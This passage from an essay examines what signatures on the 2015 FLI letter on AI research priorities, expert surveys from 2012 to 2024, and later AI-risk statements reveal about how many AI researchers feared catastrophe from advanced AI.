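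Selman saw the letter as a way to calm the press. A researcher who agreed with him could have signed because of the headlines about killer machines, to show that serious people had more sensible concerns.

The circumstances therefore add some evidence, beyond the text itself, for the third of the five claims set out earlier, that a signer was willing to have catastrophic risk discussed and perhaps thought it deserved a little research. They add much less for the fourth claim, that the probability of catastrophe is at least 5 percent.

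### How much a signature should change an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signature indicates a belief. It is the probability that someone signs if they hold the belief, divided by the probability that they sign if they don't. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose 20 percent of AI researchers hold the fourth claim. They are somewhat keener than their colleagues on safety research, so 60 percent of them would sign a mild letter, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 120 of the 200 who hold the claim would sign, and so would 320 of the other 800. About 27 percent of the 440 signers would then hold the claim. A signature alone should therefore raise the estimated probability that a particular researcher holds it only slightly, from 20 percent to 27 percent.

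Suppose the organisers had instead written that AI might well cause human extinction. Perhaps 50 percent of the people who believe the claim would sign that letter, along with 5 percent of the others, who might sign to please a colleague or without reading carefully. The letter would get only 140 signatures, but 100 of them, about 71 percent, would come from people who believe the claim.

The general formula for the share of signers who hold a belief is

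b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × n)

where b is the share of the whole field that holds it, h is the proportion of holders who sign, and n is the proportion of non-holders who sign. What matters about h and n is their ratio. It is 1.5 for the mild letter and 10 for the explicit one.

The share of signatories who hold the claim doesn't depend on the size of the field, so a larger field would add signatures without raising the share. With 10,000 researchers, the mild letter would have 4,400 signatures, and the share would still be 27 percent. It would also be 27 percent if only half of the original 1,000 ever heard of the letter, since 60 of the 220 signatures would come from people who hold the claim. The share can even fall as the list grows. If the organisers persuaded more non-holders, so that 80 percent of them signed, the list would grow from 440 names to 760 and the share would fall to about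 16 percent.

The starting share matters a great deal, as the table shows for the same invented signing rates.

| Share of the field holding claim 4 | Share of signers of the mild letter | Share of signers of the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7 percent | 34 percent |
| 20 percent | 27 percent | 71 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 91 percent |

In the middle column, the answer is always close to the starting number. The mild letter could seem to confirm the belief that half of all AI researchers feared catastrophe, or the belief that almost none did, depending on which the reader already held. This may be partly why Alexander and Popular Science could both be comfortable with the same letter.

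The same signature is strong evidence that the signer accepts the first, milder claim, that safety research is worthwhile. Suppose 60 percent of the field accepts that claim, and half of them would sign, but only 1 percent of those who reject it would. Then about 99 percent of signers would accept the claim.

Perhaps the association with Musk and Bostrom put sceptics off, so that far fewer than 40 percent of them would have signed. But if 20 percent of the field holds the fourth claim, its holders would be a majority of the signers only if they were more than four times as likely to sign as everyone else. For example, if 60 percent of holders would sign, the rate among the others would have to be below 15 percent. At least seven of the first 16 printed names belong to people who publicly played down the danger: Horvitz, Selman, George, Phoenix, LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni. FLI may have made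 a special effort to recruit such famous people, so they aren't a fair sample, but the association doesn't seem to have put many sceptics off.

The ratio could also be lower than 1.5. A researcher who expected disaster might have thought the letter too weak to be worth signing. Yudkowsky and his colleagues did sign, which suggests that declining for that reason was uncommon, at least among people with ties to the organisers.

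### Some researchers or most researchers?

A few good examples are enough to show that some serious AI researchers are concerned about catastrophe. But showing that most AI researchers are concerned requires some way of finding out the views of researchers who have said nothing.

The existence claim was true in 2015, and there was evidence for it apart from the letter. Russell had said so in his own words. Alexander's list also includes David McAllester, who had chaired the group on long-term control at the AAAI panel. A newspaper reported that he thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and that this could be "incredibly dangerous". The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton told the audience in San Juan that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within their lifetimes. He warned that such machines "will not be under our control",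 and that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Neither McAllester nor Sutton is among the 112 signers whose names the magazine printed.

That was enough to refute the claim that genuine AI researchers weren't worried, as Alexander set out to do. But people could still argue about who counted as serious. *Diary of a Doomer* says that Russell's advocacy should have settled the matter, but recalls that researchers in the author's own circle dismissed him instead. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio also signed, and nobody in deep learning could dismiss all three, but LeCun and Bengio were saying at the time that they weren't alarmed. With exceptions such as Legg, the signers whose standing was hardest to question were not the ones who had expressed the most worry.

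Some readers went from the existence claim to something like the majority claim without noticing. One commenter on Alexander's essay wrote that a "bunch" of researchers were concerned with safety, and that this was "more or less equivalent to the case of global warming in climatology". Climate scientists had surveyed their colleagues and reviewed thousands of papers to find out how many agreed. Alexander had only listed about a dozen people, including Turing and Good, who had both died.

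The opposite claim, that most AI researchers were not extremely concerned about superintelligence, was no better supported. Popular Science's article on the letter put the researchers who were extremely concerned "in the extreme minority". This may have been true, but the writer didn't say how anyone had counted them, and quoted only two researchers, Selman and Krakovna.

Another commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that people who expect machines to become very powerful may be more likely to study AI, which would bias even a complete count of researchers' views. He compared this to astrophysicists, who seem unusually hopeful about finding microbes on Mars, perhaps because hopeful people are more likely to go into the field. Alexander replied that the objection was reasonable as long as the same critics didn't also dismiss everyone outside the field as ignorant, because then they could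 never trust anybody. A third reader thought it was consistent to distrust both groups for different reasons.

People also disagree more generally about whether the number of signatures should persuade anyone. The philosopher Agnes Callard, as quoted by The Outline, objected that numbers "generate a pressure to believe that isn't grounded in explanatory force". Extra names don't make an argument any better. A blog post in reply, *Philosopher* (2019), argued that numbers matter, that expertise matters more, and that petitions often contain arguments too. Both points have some merit for the 2015 letter. Expert opinion is evidence for people who can't evaluate the arguments themselves, but signatures are evidence only of the opinion they report, which here was about research.

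### What became respectable

After January 2015, AI researchers could discuss the long-term dangers of their work in public with much less risk to their reputations. This conclusion is weaker than either claim, but it has better support.

People who had been worried for years noticed the difference at once. In the LessWrong forum thread *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, one user was impressed that FLI had got the "Big Three" of deep learning to sign. When the same user had asked Bengio about the ethics of machine learning at a conference in 2014, Bengio had asked whether he was talking to a reporter. Another user wondered whether the forum's members should sign at all, or whether they would look like a giant puppy "jumping up and down while barking loudly" just as serious people were starting to pay attention. In July, MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) called the San Juan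 conference the turning point. Its author had arrived expecting to deal with objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk.

The number and eminence of the signatories matter for this conclusion, regardless of how likely the president of AAAI privately thought a catastrophe was. Each name made signing safer for the next person, so many signatures could accumulate without anyone becoming more worried.

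This new respectability had limits. It applied most clearly to the phrase "robust and beneficial", under which a researcher could work on anything from software verification to containing a superintelligence. Somebody who predicted human extinction at a machine-learning conference might still have been received badly. Atkinson's accusation of paranoia, eleven months after the letter, shows that the signatures hadn't convinced everyone outside the field.

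### Did believers and sceptics want the same thing?

Alexander worried that his list would make the field look divided into two hostile camps, which was not his impression. He thought the sceptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that it would be idiotic to ban AI research. He agreed with both, and wrote that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. According to Alexander, sceptics and believers both thought that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary problems and that nobody should panic. They differed in which of these they emphasised.

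He had good quotations to support this. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far in the future, "we still need to think about it", and suggested ethics panels like those biologists had set up before genetic engineering became common. Horvitz had told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify some effort now, even if the more extreme scenarios had only a "low, small chance" of happening. This is essentially the insurance argument in the priorities document. Two days after Alexander's essay, Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) recommended it to FLI's readers and summarised the consensus as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

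The thesis explains how Yudkowsky and LeCun could sign the same text, and why the headlines annoyed so many signers. It also explains why the arguments of 2015 so often seemed to be about tone. If both sides wanted a few people to start work, they could still disagree about whether Musk's talk of demons would help or frighten away investors and students.

But people can agree on a small first step while disagreeing enormously about the danger. To use invented numbers again, suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and a believer puts it at one in ten. Both think catastrophe would be as bad as losing 10 trillion dollars, and that a research programme would remove a hundredth of the danger. The sceptic should then be willing to pay up to 10 million dollars for the programme, and the believer up to 10 billion. Both would sign a letter in favour of spending 5 million,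 and their disagreement would emerge only if somebody proposed a much larger sum, such as 5 billion.

The phrase "a couple of bright people" obscures the same difference in views. Selman meant it more or less literally, whereas Russell wanted to reorient the whole field. One of Alexander's readers wrote that he would like more than a few people to work on AI risk, and that this presumably made him "an AI risk fanatic".

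Alexander conceded that there were "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". He thought they came down to how suddenly machines might become much more capable than people. If it happens gradually, researchers can watch less dangerous systems misbehave and fix problems as they appear, and LeCun's remark that "we have quite a bit of time" is reasonable. If it happens too fast for anyone to react, researchers must have solved the problems beforehand, and waiting could be fatal. Alexander saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood this second possibility. That is a large exception to his thesis about agreement, because the second possibility was the main reason the believers were worried.

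If Alexander was right that believers and sceptics both wanted research to begin, the signatures are weak evidence of concern. The signers asked for that research, so both groups would have been about equally likely to sign, and a signature would do little to distinguish a believer from a sceptic.

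## What researchers answered when asked directly

Pollsters, unlike the letter's organisers, can record disagreement and ask about catastrophe directly. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered thought the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cited Michie's result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reported a poll they had run about two years before the letter.

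### The poll of 2012–13

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups. The first had attended a conference Müller organised on the philosophy and theory of AI. The second had come to meetings in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a small branch of AI whose members want to build general intelligence directly. The third were members of the Greek professional association for AI, and the fourth were the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

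They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They told respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, then asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents answered by dividing 100 percent among five outcomes. The last two columns show the average probability for the two worst outcomes.

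| Group | Replies | Response rate | "On balance bad" | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI meetings | 72 of 111 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| **All** | **170 of 549** | **31%** | **13%** | **18%** |

Müller and Bostrom summarised this by saying that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. That figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI meetings sent 42 percent of the replies, and they gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. Weighted by the number of replies, the average for that probability is about 22 percent in the two conference groups and about 7 percent in the two groups of mostly technical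 researchers. Toby Walsh, one of the letter's early signers, complained about the mixture in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), pointing out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI and that the AGI group had been the keenest to answer.

The most-cited authors are the group most like the letter's famous signers. On average, they gave a 21 percent chance that HLMI would turn out badly and a 60 percent chance that it would turn out well. They gave existential catastrophe an average of 8 percent, which is above the 5 percent needed for claim 4, that catastrophe is substantially likely. But an average doesn't show how many people gave a high number. If all 29 answered the question, anywhere from two to all 29 of them could have put the probability at 5 percent or more.

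Journalists also got this wrong. In May 2015, the security company Sophos ran the headline *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* on its news site. The 18 percent in Müller and Bostrom's results was an average probability across all four groups, not the share of experts who held that belief.

The survey also provides no direct evidence of what the 71 most-cited authors who didn't reply believed. The invitation told them that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book with "Dangers" in its subtitle, which might have attracted worried people and put off those who found the topic silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at Müller's conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether others felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who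 hadn't replied, 17 of them most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. The three who then answered expected HLMI somewhat earlier than their groups' averages, so there was no sign that the majority who hadn't replied thought it was further off, but three people are far too few to be sure. Müller and Bostrom reported this comparison only for dates, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents were less afraid.

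The poll offers fairly good support for claim 2, that AI might surpass people in the foreseeable future. Among the most-cited authors, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2050, although matching an ordinary person is a lower bar than surpassing people. These authors gave catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent, so at least some of them believed claim 3, that AI could be catastrophic. Nobody asked them whether the danger merited research, so the results aren't evidence for or against claim 1 or claim 5.

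### Etzioni asks when, and Dafoe and Russell object

Oren Etzioni, who had signed the letter, didn't trust Bostrom's numbers and ran his own poll in 2016. He asked Fellows of AAAI, an honour for distinguished AI researchers, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. He got 80 replies, a response rate of 41 percent, which implies that he wrote to about 195 people. The results appear in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*:

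- in the next 10 years: none
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 percent
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 percent
- never: 25 percent

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Since 92.5 percent of the Fellows had chosen one of the last two answers, he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. MIT Technology Review published his article under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

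Stuart Russell, one of the 80 respondents, had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to see this reported as a belief that AI was not a threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but reported the answers as a judgement of danger. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if those are more than 25 years away. They added that the headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Bostrom thought the experts in his own poll had put too little probability on late dates, so he too might have answered "more than 25 years".

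This objection is correct, and it refutes Etzioni's headline. We can't even learn much about claim 2 from his poll. A Fellow who thinks superintelligence will probably take 60 years may still see a 10 percent chance that it takes 20, and Etzioni's form had no place to record that. Only the 25 percent who answered "never" gave an answer that implies superintelligence itself won't hurt anybody.

Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom's paper neither confirms nor refutes this, because it gives only the group's averages for the two outcomes, which add up to 21 percent. Most respondents could have been above 15 percent or below it. For example, ten people at 40 percent and 19 at 11 percent would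 also average 21 percent. Dafoe and Russell may have used the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom said they had put online, but the page they named, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now shows only a reference to the paper.

Even if accurate, the claim sounds stronger than it is. "More than half of the respondents" could mean 15 people, since only 29 replied. Most of the 21 percent is for outcomes that were only "on balance bad", which might include mass unemployment or a surveillance state that people eventually get rid of. The respondents were also assuming that HLMI would exist.

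Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that scientists should assess the risk of AI with data, which his article had offered. He accepted that he and his critics differed on many details and wrote that "time will tell". He didn't answer the main objection, that his data weren't about risk.

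Both sides of this argument had signed or helped write the same letter less than two years earlier, but neither tried to settle the question by counting the letter's signatures.

### Machine-learning authors in 2016

Dafoe and four colleagues had already asked researchers the question that Etzioni left out by the time he responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports their survey, which they tried to send to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21 percent) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey is the nearest thing to a direct measure of what AI researchers believed around the time of the letter.

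They defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The full wording of the questions is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The table pairs each of the five claims with the closest question.

| Claim | Nearest question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety research is worthwhile | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | 48% more, 12% less |
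| 2. AI might surpass people | How likely is HLMI within 20 years? | Median 10% |
| 3. This could be catastrophic and merits some research | Does Russell's argument about advanced AI point at an important problem? | 70% said at least moderately important |
| 4. Catastrophe is substantially likely | If HLMI exists, how likely is an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction? | Median 5% |
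| 5. Preventing it is a top priority | How valuable is work on Russell's problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | 8% more valuable, 63% less |

The question about safety research closely matched what the signers had recommended. Grace and colleagues defined such research broadly, giving examples that included formal verification, making machine-learning systems easier for people to interpret, policy research and work on long-term existential risks. A researcher could want more of it for any of the reasons people had for signing. Slightly under half wanted society to give it a higher priority, and 41 percent thought the current level was about right. Some of that 41 percent probably accepted claim 1 too, because Musk's grants had started paying for such research the year before, and someone can think that work is worthwhile without wanting more of it.

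For the question about Russell's argument, respondents read part of the passage about utility functions in which he dismisses "spooky emergent consciousness". Later in the excerpt, he considers a system that is optimising a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, because those values don't affect the objective. For example, a program that plans delivery routes to minimise only fuel and time will schedule as little sleep for the drivers as it can. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

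Eleven percent said this was not a real problem, and 19 percent said it was not an important one. Thirty-one percent thought it was moderately important, 34 percent rated it one level higher, and 5 percent put it among the most important problems in the field. So most of these researchers accepted that Russell had identified a real problem. Whether they also thought it could be catastrophic is less clear, because the excerpt refers only to a solution that may be "highly undesirable", which could describe something as limited as a tired driver. If we rely on this question alone, the 70 percent who rated the problem at least moderately important is therefore an upper estimate for claim 3.

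Sixty-three percent of them thought that working on Russell's problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8 percent thought it more valuable. These answers are easy to reconcile if advanced AI is a long way off, or if nobody can make much progress until they know what it will look like, as Legg had said in 2011. Russell wanted a "fundamental reorientation of the field", and on this evidence no more than about one in twelve machine-learning researchers agreed with him.

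The most surprising result, on claim 4, was that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more that HLMI would be extremely bad in the long run. From what Dileep George and Yann LeCun were telling journalists in early 2015, one would have expected far fewer. The survey was confidential, so the result somewhat supports Russell's report that senior colleagues were more concerned in private than in public, although most respondents weren't senior.

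The 5 percent median calls for caution. Claim 4's threshold is also 5 percent, and because people like round numbers, a large share of the upper half may have answered exactly "5". If the threshold were 6 percent, the share that reached it could be well below half. Respondents were also assuming that HLMI would exist. Someone who gave 5 percent on that assumption, and thought there was an 80 percent chance that HLMI would ever exist, would put the overall probability at 4 percent, at least for catastrophes that need HLMI. The same respondents were also fairly optimistic, with median probabilities of 20 percent for an "extremely good" outcome and 25 percent for a good one.

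Half of them thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29 percent thought it likely. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. These answers resemble the "overall skepticism" of the 2009 AAAI panel.

If about half the field already held claim 4 in January 2015, many signers must have held it too, but their signatures would have added little to that estimate.

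AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that ran the survey, wrote on its results page that it was hard to know from public statements whether one was hearing "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". The survey is some evidence that many quieter researchers shared the views of the vocal ones, at least on the milder claims.

### Who replied, and what the wording did to the answers

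Nearly four in five of the authors didn't reply, so the same arithmetic applies as to the letter. For example, if 176 of the 352 respondents held claim 4, the share among all 1,634 authors could be anywhere from 11 percent (if none of the other 1,282 held it) to 89 percent (if all of them did).

The extremes are much less plausible than they were for the letter, though, because researchers couldn't easily base their decision to reply on their opinions. Grace and colleagues left the survey's content and purpose out of the invitation, kept the survey to 12 minutes and paid people to complete it. Scott Alexander, who had been waiting for a better survey than Bostrom's, wrote on Slate Star Codex in 2017 that this one didn't oversample "experts at weird futurist conferences".

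Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 399 authors who hadn't answered, and described their differences from respondents as small. The differences in their table look somewhat larger than that. Respondents had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years and had about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for non-respondents. Junior researchers were evidently more likely to answer the 12-minute questionnaire. Seniority and citations made no clear difference to when people expected HLMI, but the paper doesn't report whether they affected people's views of the danger. This omission matters when comparing the survey with the letter, because most of the academics among the letter's printed signers were professors.

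The survey's funders included FLI, which had published the letter, and Open Philanthropy. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the whole series of surveys, Grace responded to the suspicion that the results might be biased to please such donors. She wrote that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend 100,000 dollars on that and then reintroduce it. This is a fair answer to a charge of dishonesty, but funders can also influence which questions seem worth asking.

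Wording is probably a bigger problem than non-response. Grace and colleagues asked some people how likely HLMI was within 20 years, and the median answer was 10 percent. They asked others about a series of occupations, from truck driver to surgeon, and then asked how likely it was that machines could do all occupations within 20 years. The median answer was 0.01 percent, a thousand times lower. The second probability should have been at least as high as the first, because a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation.

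Most researchers accepted claim 2 under the first wording, but most would call the chance negligible under the second. Nobody knows which answer is closer to what they thought, and many may not have had a settled opinion until someone asked. A third of respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when something like HLMI would arrive.

If probabilities can shift by a factor of a thousand, a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome can't be very precise either. AI Impacts acknowledged that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". People who aren't used to thinking in probabilities may write 5 percent when they mean "very unlikely", and would not stand by that figure if told it made human extinction about as likely as throwing an eleven with two dice. The answers given in words are more reliable, because it is hard to tick "not a real problem"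 by accident, and only 11 percent ticked it.

### The surveys since 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with nearly identical questions. The table lists the dates by which researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving.

| Survey | Where respondents had published | Replies | 50 percent date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | two conferences | 352 | 2061 |
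| 2022 | two conferences | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | six venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | six venues | 2,052 | 2042 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers about the danger more explicitly than in 2016. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About 20,000 people received invitations and 15 percent replied. Among the 1,321 people who got this version of the question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Other respondents got one of two similar versions, and all three had medians of 5 or 10 percent.

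*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience almost the same question before a public event at Harvard. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The survey came more than two years later and its wording differed slightly, but much of the gap must come from self-selection, since people who worry about AI go to events about AI risk.

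Critics suspected that something similar, if milder, had happened in the researchers' survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This is a good objection, since researchers at those conferences might well rank other harms higher. Mitchell had also ignored her own invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers who ask her to do more work. That is less worrying, because reluctance to do unpaid work for strangers isn't obviously connected to any opinion about extinction, and AI Impacts does pay participants.

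Grace's best evidence against the suspicion comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent. They can hardly have taken the survey because they were alarmed, so an excess of alarmed people can't explain the result. But an answer from someone who can't remember ever thinking about the question isn't worth much as expert opinion.

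AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026. The fullest account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 10 percent of the recipients replied. After removing people who had been invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

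Most respondents therefore held claim 4 by the end of 2024, this time without being asked to assume that HLMI would exist. Claim 1 had also gained support, with 72 percent favouring more safety research, up from 48 percent in 2016. Claim 2 is no longer much disputed if the typical researcher thinks HLMI is as likely as not by 2042. However, the same respondents put the automation of all occupations at 2098, a gap that AI Impacts couldn't explain either.

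Claim 5 still had much less support. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent of respondents chose a faster pace and 34 percent chose a slower one. Eighty-three percent felt substantial or extreme concern about false information, compared with 46 percent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. That is probably the study by O'Donovan and colleagues that Grace criticised for its 4 percent response rate. It doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes.

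These are the latest results in the series, but the answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts released them. AI Impacts warned that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. In 2015, by contrast, 15 of the 112 signers whose names were printed worked for Google or DeepMind.

These larger surveys may not show what the signers of 2015 believed. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023, but that agreement may be a coincidence. Opinions about AI were clearly changing, since the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years closer over the same seven years. The respondents weren't the same people either. In 2016 half of them had been in the field for six years or less, and many of those who published in 2023 would have been students, or still at school, when FLI released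 the letter. By 2023 AI Impacts was also drawing on four more venues, and anyone who answered had seen language models do things that few researchers expected in 2015.

Even the 2016 survey began almost 16 months after the letter, and less than two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Some respondents had presumably read about the letter or signed it, and may have taken the danger more seriously because so many eminent colleagues seemed to.

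## What signers did when later statements said more

The surveys were anonymous, so they can't show what Geoffrey Hinton or Bart Selman thought. Later open letters are more useful for this because people signed them by name. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers could sign four statements that went further than the 2015 letter. A person who feared catastrophe in 2015 would probably have been willing to sign at least one of them, so signing none suggests that a person did not. Signing one is much weaker evidence of fear in 2015, since someone who signed in 2023 might have started worrying in 2022.

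### From "pitfalls" to "extinction"

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, where they drew up the 23 principles published as *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Most are about nearer matters such as privacy and legal responsibility, but the last five concern the long term. Under the 21st, people must plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with efforts "commensurate with" the risks' expected impact. Of the 5,720 people who eventually signed the principles, 1,797 were AI or robotics researchers.

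The principles came much closer to naming the danger than the 2015 letter, which had mentioned only "pitfalls". But "expected impact" means probability multiplied by size. Someone who put the probability of human extinction at one in a billion would expect a loss of about eight lives, and could sign while concluding that almost no effort was needed. The signers also agreed to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". These principles support claim 2, that AI might surpass people, and a mild form of claim 3, that this could be catastrophic.

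FLI's letter of March 2023 was the first of the four to ask AI companies to stop doing something. The signers called on them to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) reproduces the text, including the argument that society had already paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects on society". The dangers in the letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to a loss of control over civilisation, and a signer might have had any of these in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures.

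Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence for people to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 letter had not mentioned extinction. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously.

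Anyone who signed that sentence and meant it accepted claim 3 and something close to claim 5, that reducing the danger should be a top priority. Signing didn't commit anyone to claim 4, that catastrophe is substantially likely, because the sentence gives no probability. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent could still sign it. Although the sentence was only 22 words long, it could still be misunderstood. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, later explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction".

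The most demanding statement came in October 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported its release on the 22nd, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page has a date in September. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people could develop it safely. FLI's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, mentions "even the possibility of human extinction" among the dangers. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures at first, and by 2026 FLI had counted 134,015.

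### Who signed again

The table follows 15 prominent signers of the 2015 letter. "Yes" means a list of signatories or a published report names the person as a signer. "No" means the person or a published report has said he didn't sign. A dash means it's unclear whether the person signed, and shouldn't be read as a refusal.

| 2015 signer | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
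|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | – | no | yes | yes |
| Demis Hassabis | yes | no | yes | – |
| Shane Legg | – | – | yes | – |
| Mustafa Suleyman | – | – | yes | – |
| Ilya Sutskever | yes | – | yes | – |
| Bart Selman | – | yes | yes | – |
| Eric Horvitz | – | – | yes | – |
| Peter Norvig | – | – | yes | – |
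| Yann LeCun | yes | no | no | – |
| Moshe Vardi | – | yes | – | – |
| Alan Mackworth | – | yes | – | – |
| Thomas Dietterich | – | – | – | – |
| Oren Etzioni | – | – | – | – |

The extinction statement is the most useful of the four for comparison because it is short, explicit and free of detailed policy. At least nine of the first 16 names on the 2015 letter are also on it. Less famous 2015 signers also signed it, including Michael Osborne, who had spoken in San Juan about jobs, and Jacob Steinhardt, who was a doctoral student in 2015 and a Berkeley professor by 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so these names are probably genuine.

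Later signatures do not show that people who read the 2015 letter as a warning were right about what its signers believed. Selman is the clearest example. In January 2015 he said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", and in 2023 he signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Anyone who inferred his 2015 opinion from his later signatures would get it wrong, or would have to assume that he had misled a journalist.

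Horvitz and Bengio had also played down the danger around 2015 but signed the extinction statement. Horvitz may not have needed to change his mind much. In 2015 he already wanted research on loss of control, however small the risk, and someone with that view might call reducing the risk a global priority simply because extinction would be so bad. Legg had given his estimates of the risk of extinction in 2011, so his signature only confirmed that he was still concerned.

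The later lists therefore show that many of the 2015 signers had accepted claim 3 by 2023. For most of these signers, the lists don't show when they first accepted it.

### Refusing a demand

Hassabis signed the extinction statement but had refused to sign the pause letter two months earlier. He later said that a six-month moratorium would achieve nothing unless the whole world, including China, joined in and somebody monitored it. He thought a long moratorium could even make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving and many more people could afford to train a dangerous system when it ended. By contrast, there are only a few leading companies at the moment, and their heads know one another.

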